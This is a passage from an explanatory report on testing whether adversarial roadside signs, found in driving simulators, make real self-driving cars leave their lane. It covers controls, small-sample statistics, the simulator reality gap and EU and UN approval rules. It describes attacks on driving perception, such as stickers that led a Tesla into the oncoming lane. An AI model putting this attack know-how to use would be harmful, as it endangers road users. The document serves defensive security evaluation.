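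With these measurements, the team can simulate the test again as the crew actually built it. Suppose a sign ended up 10 centimetres too low and turned by 3°, and its red printed as brown. If the simulated car no longer fails with these values, the errors in the sign were enough to prevent the failure in simulation, and a safe run on the track agrees with that result. If the simulated car still fails and the real one doesn't, the difference must come from something the team hasn't measured, or from chance variation between runs.

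### Running the tests safely

Each adversarial pattern needs a random-pattern control of the same size, material and range of colours, and each location needs runs with a plain sign. A computer should choose the order of the runs so that the controls don't all come early in the day. Between runs, the team also has to clear any detections the car has stored. In Wang and colleagues' sign study, three of the four production cars still responded to a stop sign after someone had hidden it, so a sign from one run could affect the next. Restarting the driving system before each run should prevent this, but the team should confirm that it does.

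Track tests need a wide clear area, soft obstacles and a driver who can take over. In the earlier example, a pattern that added a constant 1° to the steering angle would, with no correction, take the car out of its lane in 1.1 seconds at 54 km/h. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car will move about 4.5 metres sideways at that speed, but only about 0.6 metres at 20 km/h. Slow runs are therefore a sensible start, but they give the camera more frames of the pattern and the car more time to correct itself, so they can't replace runs at the speed used in the search.

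The driver's judgement can bias the result. A cautious driver may take over early when an odd-looking sign comes into view, which can prevent a failure or be mistaken for one. The team can avoid most of this bias by setting a rule in advance, such as taking over when an alarm shows that the car is 0.9 metres off-centre, and counting every such takeover as a failure. If the driver takes over before the alarm, the team should record the run as incomplete and repeat it.

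Afterwards, the team should compare the policy's outputs, the commands and the cross-track error from the simulated and real runs. They should align the data by distance along the road rather than by time, since one car may travel slightly faster than the other.

### What signs, objects and lighting each test

Changing only the sign tests whether its pattern affects the policy, as long as the signs don't differ in any other way. Road signs often have a coating that reflects headlights back towards the car, and paper prints don't, so a plain sign bought from a supplier is a poor match for a printed adversarial one. The team should print all its signs on the same material. A car may also get sign information from a stored map, so it could respond correctly even if its camera misreads the sign.

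Moving or adding an object, such as a parked van, tests whether the attack still works when the scene changes. The object may hide the sign for part of the approach, cast a shadow on it or itself cause the planner to steer. The physical object can also differ from the simulated one. Rößle and colleagues say their twin is limited by the vehicle models that come with the simulator, so it replaces each real vehicle with the closest match in type and size. If an attack depends on a van's exact shape or colour, the test team would need to model the actual van. Foam or plastic stand-ins may also return a weaker radar signal than a real vehicle, as the mock car in the Lexus trial probably did.

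Varying the light tests whether the pattern still works when the camera records its colours and contrast differently. The crew can't set the light as a simulator user can, and other conditions change along with it. A wet road after rain reflects more, and a low sun can shine into the camera. The camera's automatic exposure also adjusts to the whole scene, so a bright sky can make a sign look darker in the image even when the light on the sign hasn't changed.

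Real recordings give some idea of how much darkness can affect detection. Rößle and colleagues trained and tested a camera-based detector separately on recordings made by day, at dusk and at night. Its average precision was 35.9 by day, 35.7 at dusk and 22.4 at night. A lidar-based detector also fell, from 79.3 by day to 66.1 at night, although lidar provides its own light. The researchers attributed that fall to fewer objects being nearby, which may also explain some of the camera detector's decline. They ran both detectors only on real recordings, so the scores don't show whether tests in the twin would have shown the same drop.

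### An illustrative design with 90 runs

In a hypothetical trial, a team tests an adversarial roadside sign that made a simulated car leave its lane on a bend. The team uses three signs (plain, random pattern and adversarial), three lighting conditions (overcast, high sun and low sun) and two positions for a parked van. The van either stands beyond the sign, where it hides nothing, or hides the sign until the car is 15 metres away.

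This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, or cells, and five runs in each cell make 90 runs. Before those runs, the team also runs all 18 cells in the twin and records its predictions.

Because every sign appears in every combination of light and van position, the team can pool runs across combinations to compare the signs. The table shows the number of runs in each comparison. The last column gives a rough 95% margin of error on the lift, assuming the car fails in 40% of the adversarial runs and 10% of the random-pattern runs, a lift of 30 points.

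| Adversarial compared with random-pattern sign | Runs per sign | Margin of error on the lift |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 30 | ±21 points |
| One van position | 15 | ±29 points |
| One lighting condition | 10 | ±36 points |
| One cell | 5 | ±50 points |

The trial could therefore detect a 30-point increase in the overall failure rate, but it couldn't show whether the attack works better in overcast weather than in low sun unless the difference were very large. Within a single cell, even three failures in five runs with the adversarial sign and none with the random one could easily be due to chance. Cross-track error would help because it measures how far the vehicle deviated in every run, not only whether the run failed.

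The schedule matters as much as the number of runs. If each run takes five minutes, including changing the sign, the 30 runs in one lighting condition take two and a half hours. The sun moves about 37° across the sky in that time, so "low sun" would not describe the whole session. A better plan is to spread the trial over five days and run each cell once a day. Each lighting condition then needs six runs a day, which take half an hour, and the sun moves only 7.5°. Spreading the runs out also keeps one unusual day from affecting all the runs in a condition. If the weather is unsuitable, the team can complete that block on another day.

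The plan still has a weakness because all 30 adversarial runs use the same sign. The team could instead print five adversarial and five random patterns and use a new pair each day. Each cell would still have five runs, but each run would use a different pattern. However, the team could no longer tell whether a difference between two days came from the weather or the patterns. Repeating a single sign is still better for testing whether one particular failure is real.

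## What a replayed failure would and would not show

If the adversarial sign in such a trial makes the real car leave its lane, the team has learned that this car can fail in this way on this bend, but would need more evidence to conclude anything broader.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This system can fail this way here | One recorded run in which the real car fails as the simulated one did |
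| The pattern caused the failure | Repeated runs with the pattern, and controls that each change one thing |
| The simulator predicts failures at this site | Replays of many patterns, including some that the simulated car passed |
| Other sites, vehicles or policies share the weakness | Trials on several of each, chosen before anyone knows how they respond |
| An attacker could use it | A trial by people with only an attacker's knowledge, access and time |
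| The risk on public roads has a given size | Data on how often people attempt such attacks, how many cars they reach and how much harm follows |

A single replay supports only the conclusion in the top row. The other conclusions don't have to be established in order. Tencent used stickers to lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane without using a driving simulator, so a team can show that a pattern works on a road without knowing whether a simulator would have predicted it.

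Even the top row depends on what "this way" means. At the GoMentum proving ground, Fremont and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian dummy. A car's centre is closer to its sides than to its front, so some runs counted as unsafe, in which the dummy approached from the side, were not near-collisions.

The researchers also played back the recorded data to see what the driving software had done in each unsafe run. One simulated failure led to two unsafe runs on the track, with different causes. In one, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In the other, the researchers attributed the danger to the planner, which switched between yielding to the dummy and overtaking it. Both runs count towards the reproduction rate, but at most one can have had the same cause as the simulated failure.

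### Using controls to find the cause

A car that leaves its lane beside an adversarial sign may have done so because of the bend, the light, the board or the colours. Each control keeps some of these the same and changes the rest.

| Control | What stays the same | Likely cause if the car still fails |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | Road, light, car | The bend, or the car itself |
| Covered sign | Board, post and shadow | The object, whatever is printed on it |
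| Random pattern | Board and a conspicuous print | Any busy pattern in that place |
| Shuffled pattern | Board and the exact colours | The colours or overall brightness |
| Moved sign | The adversarial print | Depends on where the car fails |

The team makes a shuffled pattern by cutting the adversarial image into small squares and printing them in a different order. A random pattern may be lighter or darker than the original, but a shuffled one has the same overall brightness. If the car fails on the original and passes the shuffled version, the arrangement of the colours matters.

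The crew can cover the sign with a plain cloth and uncover it between runs without moving the board, so its height and angle stay the same.

Moving the sign can help show whether it causes the swerve. Suppose the team moves it 15 metres further along the road. If the car starts to swerve about 15 metres later, the sign is almost certainly the cause. If the car swerves at the old spot, something else there is the cause, perhaps a repair in the asphalt. If the car doesn't swerve at all, the result is ambiguous, because the sign's pattern may work only with the original background or viewing angle.

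With enough runs, these controls can show that the pattern caused the failure. They don't show how the pattern affects the network, or whether the simulated car failed through the same process. To find that out, the team has to compare the recorded outputs from the simulated and real runs.

### How much a few runs can prove

Suppose the real car fails in all five runs with the adversarial sign. The true failure rate could still be below 100%, because a car that fails 80% of the time will produce five failures in a row about one time in three. A one-sided 95% bound gives the lowest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result. If all n runs fail, the lower bound L is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

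Lⁿ = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the n runs fails, the same reasoning gives an upper bound:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of runs | If every run fails, the rate is above | If no run fails, the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |

Five failures in five runs therefore support a failure rate above about 55%, and no failures in ten runs support a rate below about 26%. Because five runs is a small trial, a single safe run among them would reduce the lower bound from about 55% to 34%.

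A few runs can be enough for good evidence that the pattern had some effect. Suppose the car fails in all five runs with the adversarial sign and in none of the five with the random one, in an order randomized by a computer. If the choice of sign made no difference, the chance of all five failures falling on the adversarial runs would be 1 in 252. These ten runs would be good evidence that the pattern caused failures, but the size of the effect would remain very uncertain.

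The bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the team chose the number of runs in advance. They apply only to the conditions tested. Five runs on one overcast afternoon support a failure rate above 55% for that sign on similar afternoons, but they don't show what happens in low sun.

More runs would take a lot of time and staff. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day to set up their scenario, and another half a day for around 25 runs. At that pace, setup and 30 runs of one pattern would take more than a day on the track, and control runs would add to that.

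### Why the team must replay simulated passes

To find out whether the simulator predicts failures at the site, the team needs many patterns, and some of them must be ones that the simulated car passed. Suppose it draws 20 patterns at random from each group and replays all 40. These counts are invented:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 12 | 8 |
| Simulated car passes | 3 | 17 |

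The real car fails on 60% of the patterns in the top row and 15% of those in the bottom row, so the simulator's predictions are useful here. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points.

Suppose the bottom row had also been 12 and 8. The real car would then fail on 60% of the patterns whether or not the simulator predicted a failure, so choosing patterns at random would have worked just as well. The top row is the same in both cases, so a team that replays only simulated failures can't tell whether the simulator's predictions are useful.

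The overall share of correct predictions can also mislead. The table's 72.5% (29 out of 40) depends on the team's decision to draw equal numbers of patterns that failed and passed in simulation. Suppose the search had tried 1,000 patterns and only 50 had made the simulated car fail. At the table's rates, the simulator would be right about 84% of the time, but a rule that always predicted a pass would be right about 83% of the time, because the real car passes most patterns. The team should therefore report a separate failure rate for each row.

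It also matters which of the tests that passed in simulation a team replays. At GoMentum, only one run of such a test was unsafe, and the researchers had picked that test because similar ones failed. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the dummy in simulation, about as far as in the tests they considered comfortably safe, but came within 1.94 metres in one run on the track. At least in this case, the results of similar tests were a better warning than the distance in the test itself. A team that replays only harmless patterns whose similar patterns are also harmless will probably make its simulator look better than it is.

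### Why the worst simulated cases tend to disappoint

As in the earlier example of 1,000 random patterns, a search that keeps the highest simulated scores tends to pick patterns whose effects the simulator overstates. It also tends to discard patterns whose effects the simulator understates. Suppose 100 patterns would each push the real car 0.5 metres off its line, but the simulator predicts 0.8 metres for half of them and 0.2 metres for the other half. The search keeps the first half and discards the second. If the team replays some of each on the real car, it will find that the simulator's predictions were 0.3 metres too high for the kept patterns and 0.3 metres too low for the discarded ones, even though the average prediction across all 100 was correct.

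The team can remove part of this effect by running each chosen pattern several more times in simulation and using only the new runs as the prediction. If the errors of 0.3 metres came from random variation between runs, the new results will average 0.5 metres. If the simulator instead always draws certain colours too brightly, the new runs will give 0.8 metres again, and only a different simulator or a track test can reveal the error.

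Testing the worst simulated cases is the best way to find a dangerous pattern that works. But because those cases were selected for being the worst, a random sample gives a better estimate of how often the simulator is right. A team with 25 track runs can't do much of both.

The same problem arises on the track. If the car leaves its lane in 10% of runs whatever is on the sign, a team that tries ten useless patterns once each has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it publishes only that run, readers will see what looks like a successful replay. The remedy is to publish every run and to retest any pattern that coincided with a failure, without counting the original failure in the new results.

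### When the real car does not fail

A pattern that made the simulated car drive off the road may have no visible effect on the real one. The main explanations are that the simulated failure was an artefact of the simulator, that the team rebuilt the test inaccurately, or that the result varies from run to run.

Variation between runs is the easiest to check, because the team only has to repeat the run. In one of the GoMentum tests, the closest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Fremont and colleagues repeated identical simulations five times and got slightly different paths each time, although the simulator was deterministic. They attribute this to the driving software or its connection to the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 mapping study that such variation makes the reality gap harder to measure but is not part of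 the gap.

If the simulated car fails every time and the real car never does, the team can return to kinematic replay, the method for comparing ordinary drives. The team runs the policy on camera footage from the real run with the adversarial pattern and on images rendered from the same positions, then does the same for a run with the random pattern. For each set of images, the team subtracts the steering under the random pattern from the steering under the adversarial pattern to get the extra steering that the adversarial pattern causes.

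Suppose the comparison gives these results, again invented:

| Images | Extra steering |
|---|---|
| Rendered, with the colours the team intended | 1.8° |
| Real footage | 0.6° |
| Rendered, with colours corrected to match the footage | 0.7° |

Here the printed colours account for nearly all the loss. The test reconstructed the attack poorly, so a better print might restore the effect. If the corrected colours had still given 1.8°, the team would next correct the camera angle, the exposure and the position of the sign. If the effect survived these corrections, it would probably be an artefact of the simulator, caused for example by a flaw in how it draws fine edges.

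The team can test this by cutting the sign out of the real frames and pasting it into the rendered ones. If the pattern loses its effect, the cause is how the sign looks in the real frames. If it keeps its effect, the team should look at the rest of the scene.

If the real footage also produces about 1.8° of extra steering, the cause lies after the policy, not in the images. Another module may have overruled the policy, or the real car may respond less sharply to commands than the simulated one. The team can send the commands recorded on the real car to the simulated car and see whether it follows the same path.

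This method cannot test how the policy responds once the car has begun to drift, because the real car stayed in its lane and its footage contains no views from the positions that the simulated car reached. To record those views, a driver can steer the real car slowly along the simulated car's path. If the policy keeps steering the wrong way on this footage, the pattern could have kept the car drifting once it had started, but its initial effect on the steering was too weak.

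Fremont and colleagues did a simpler version of this diagnosis on whole runs. They worked out when the dummy had moved on the track and simulated the test again with that timing. They then compared the simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two timed paths. Two paths have a distance of 1 if they differ by 1 metre at one point, or if one lags the other by 1 second throughout.

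In the four runs with accurate position data, the average distance between the real path and the simulated ones was between 5 and 11, compared with between 1 and 4 among repeated simulations of the same run. Variation between simulations explains only part of the mismatch. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. In the simulation, the driving software also would not start from the real car's starting position, so the researchers had to move the car a little. They suggest choosing tests whose repeated simulations agree closely, because the results are more likely to recur on the track.

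### Other vehicles, attackers and road risk

Five failures with one car are much stronger evidence about that car than about others. To generalise to other cars, sites or policies, the team has to count those instead of runs. If it chose ten car models at random and the sign worked on none of them, the table would give an upper bound of about 26% on the share of models vulnerable to that sign. Wang and colleagues' trial on production cars suggests that this is the right way to count, because each printed pattern hid a sign either in all three runs or in none. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that a physical test on a small-scale car does not by itself show that the result transfers to a full-size one.

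A replayed failure would not show that an attacker could use the pattern, because the test team has advantages that an attacker lacks. It may have the policy's weights, a surveyed site, and time to adjust the print until the car's camera records the right colours. A fair test would give a second team only what an outsider could obtain, such as a public model and photographs taken from the road. That team would make its own sign and put it up once, without a practice run.

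An attacker can also get many more trials than the test team. If a sign makes one passing car in a hundred leave its lane, a test of ten runs has a 90% chance of recording no failures, and the team might reasonably report that the attack didn't transfer. On a road used by 1,000 such cars a day, the same sign would cause about ten failures a day.

The size of the risk on public roads depends on several quantities:

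injuries per year = attacks attempted per year × vulnerable cars that pass each one before someone removes it × chance that a car fails × injuries per failure

A replay measures only the chance that an attack makes the car fail at one site. Five failures in five runs put that chance between 55% and 100%, a range of less than a factor of two. The number of failures on real roads also depends on how often someone attempts the attack, which could be once a year or a thousand times. More track runs would therefore barely narrow the estimate of total failures.

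### Is a controlled replay too artificial?

Critics of track demonstrations object that the researchers arrange everything so that the attack succeeds. The researchers choose the bend, weather, speed and pattern, keep other traffic away, and try again if something goes wrong. Tesla raised a mild version of this objection when it responded to the sticker trial by saying that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings. Defenders reply that the purpose of security testing is to prove that a weakness exists. If a manufacturer claims that no sign can make its car leave its lane, one sign that does refutes the claim, however carefully the researchers placed it.

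The critics are right that the success rate in such a trial is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on ordinary roads. The team selected the pattern because it was extreme, and probably chose the site because the car had little room there. But the critics' objection is weaker against the claim that the pattern caused the failure. Fixing the light, speed and position lets the team compare an adversarial sign with a random one, and a trial in uncontrolled traffic would give much weaker evidence of cause.

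The defenders are right that one failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, and that a real attacker would also choose a favourable bend and wait for the right light. But they claim too much if the demonstration relied on access no attacker has. A sign computed from a manufacturer's private weights shows that the policy has a flaw the manufacturer should want to know about, but not that a stranger could find the same sign.

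If an attack found in simulation fails on the real car, the car may still be vulnerable, because the search may have missed a better pattern. A track programme that reports only successful attacks can therefore reveal weaknesses but can't give much reassurance that a car is safe.

### What EU and UN rules require

Regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer offers simulated tests as evidence of safety. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. Approval may not rest on simulation alone, and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road.

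A manufacturer that uses simulation has to compare it with the real world. It chooses measures such as detection rates, positions or the moment of braking, justifies how large a difference it will accept, and shows that the results stay within that limit. It also has to estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and add a safety margin where necessary. The approval authority assesses this evidence and can choose to run its own physical tests of the simulation tools. The 2022 text doesn't set a numerical limit for the difference.

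The European Commission requires a manufacturer to validate its simulator in enough scenarios that it will perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside that set. This is especially hard to meet for adversarial attacks, because an adversarial search looks for unusual inputs on which the simulator may behave differently. Agreement between the simulator and a real vehicle on ordinary drives is weak evidence that they will agree on those inputs. The manufacturer must also explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour, which could expose some of the faults that a search would otherwise exploit.

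A separate UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers driver-assistance systems. It has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulation tools.

New UN rules for automated driving take a similar approach. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). One of the two texts, the global technical regulation, calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows these negotiations. An amendment listed on the same site requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

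The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet binding when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

The UN rules leave much of the judgement to assessors. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a proposed explanation of the draft regulation on GlobalAutoRegs, even the tests that check a manufacturer's claims may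 be virtual, provided they stay within what the simulation tools can do.

The EU regulation's testing and simulation requirements do not mention adversarial attacks. The perception system must cope with faulty sensor data and "adverse environmental conditions", and the examples of critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun. The minimum list of tests covers speed-limit signs, roadworks and objects in the lane, but not altered signs or misleading road markings. Manufacturers must report yearly on cybersecurity incidents and vehicle tampering, but it is unclear from the list of reportable events whether a misleading roadside sign would count.

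The published summaries of the UN rules don't mention adversarial attacks either, but a summary is weak evidence of what the full regulation covers. A separate UN regulation, No. 155, covers vehicle cybersecurity. A UN working group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and that document could address adversarial attacks. The EU text already lets an approval authority request extra scenarios within the vehicle's normal operating conditions. The authority could argue that an altered sign is one of these scenarios, but the list of tests doesn't require it to request one.
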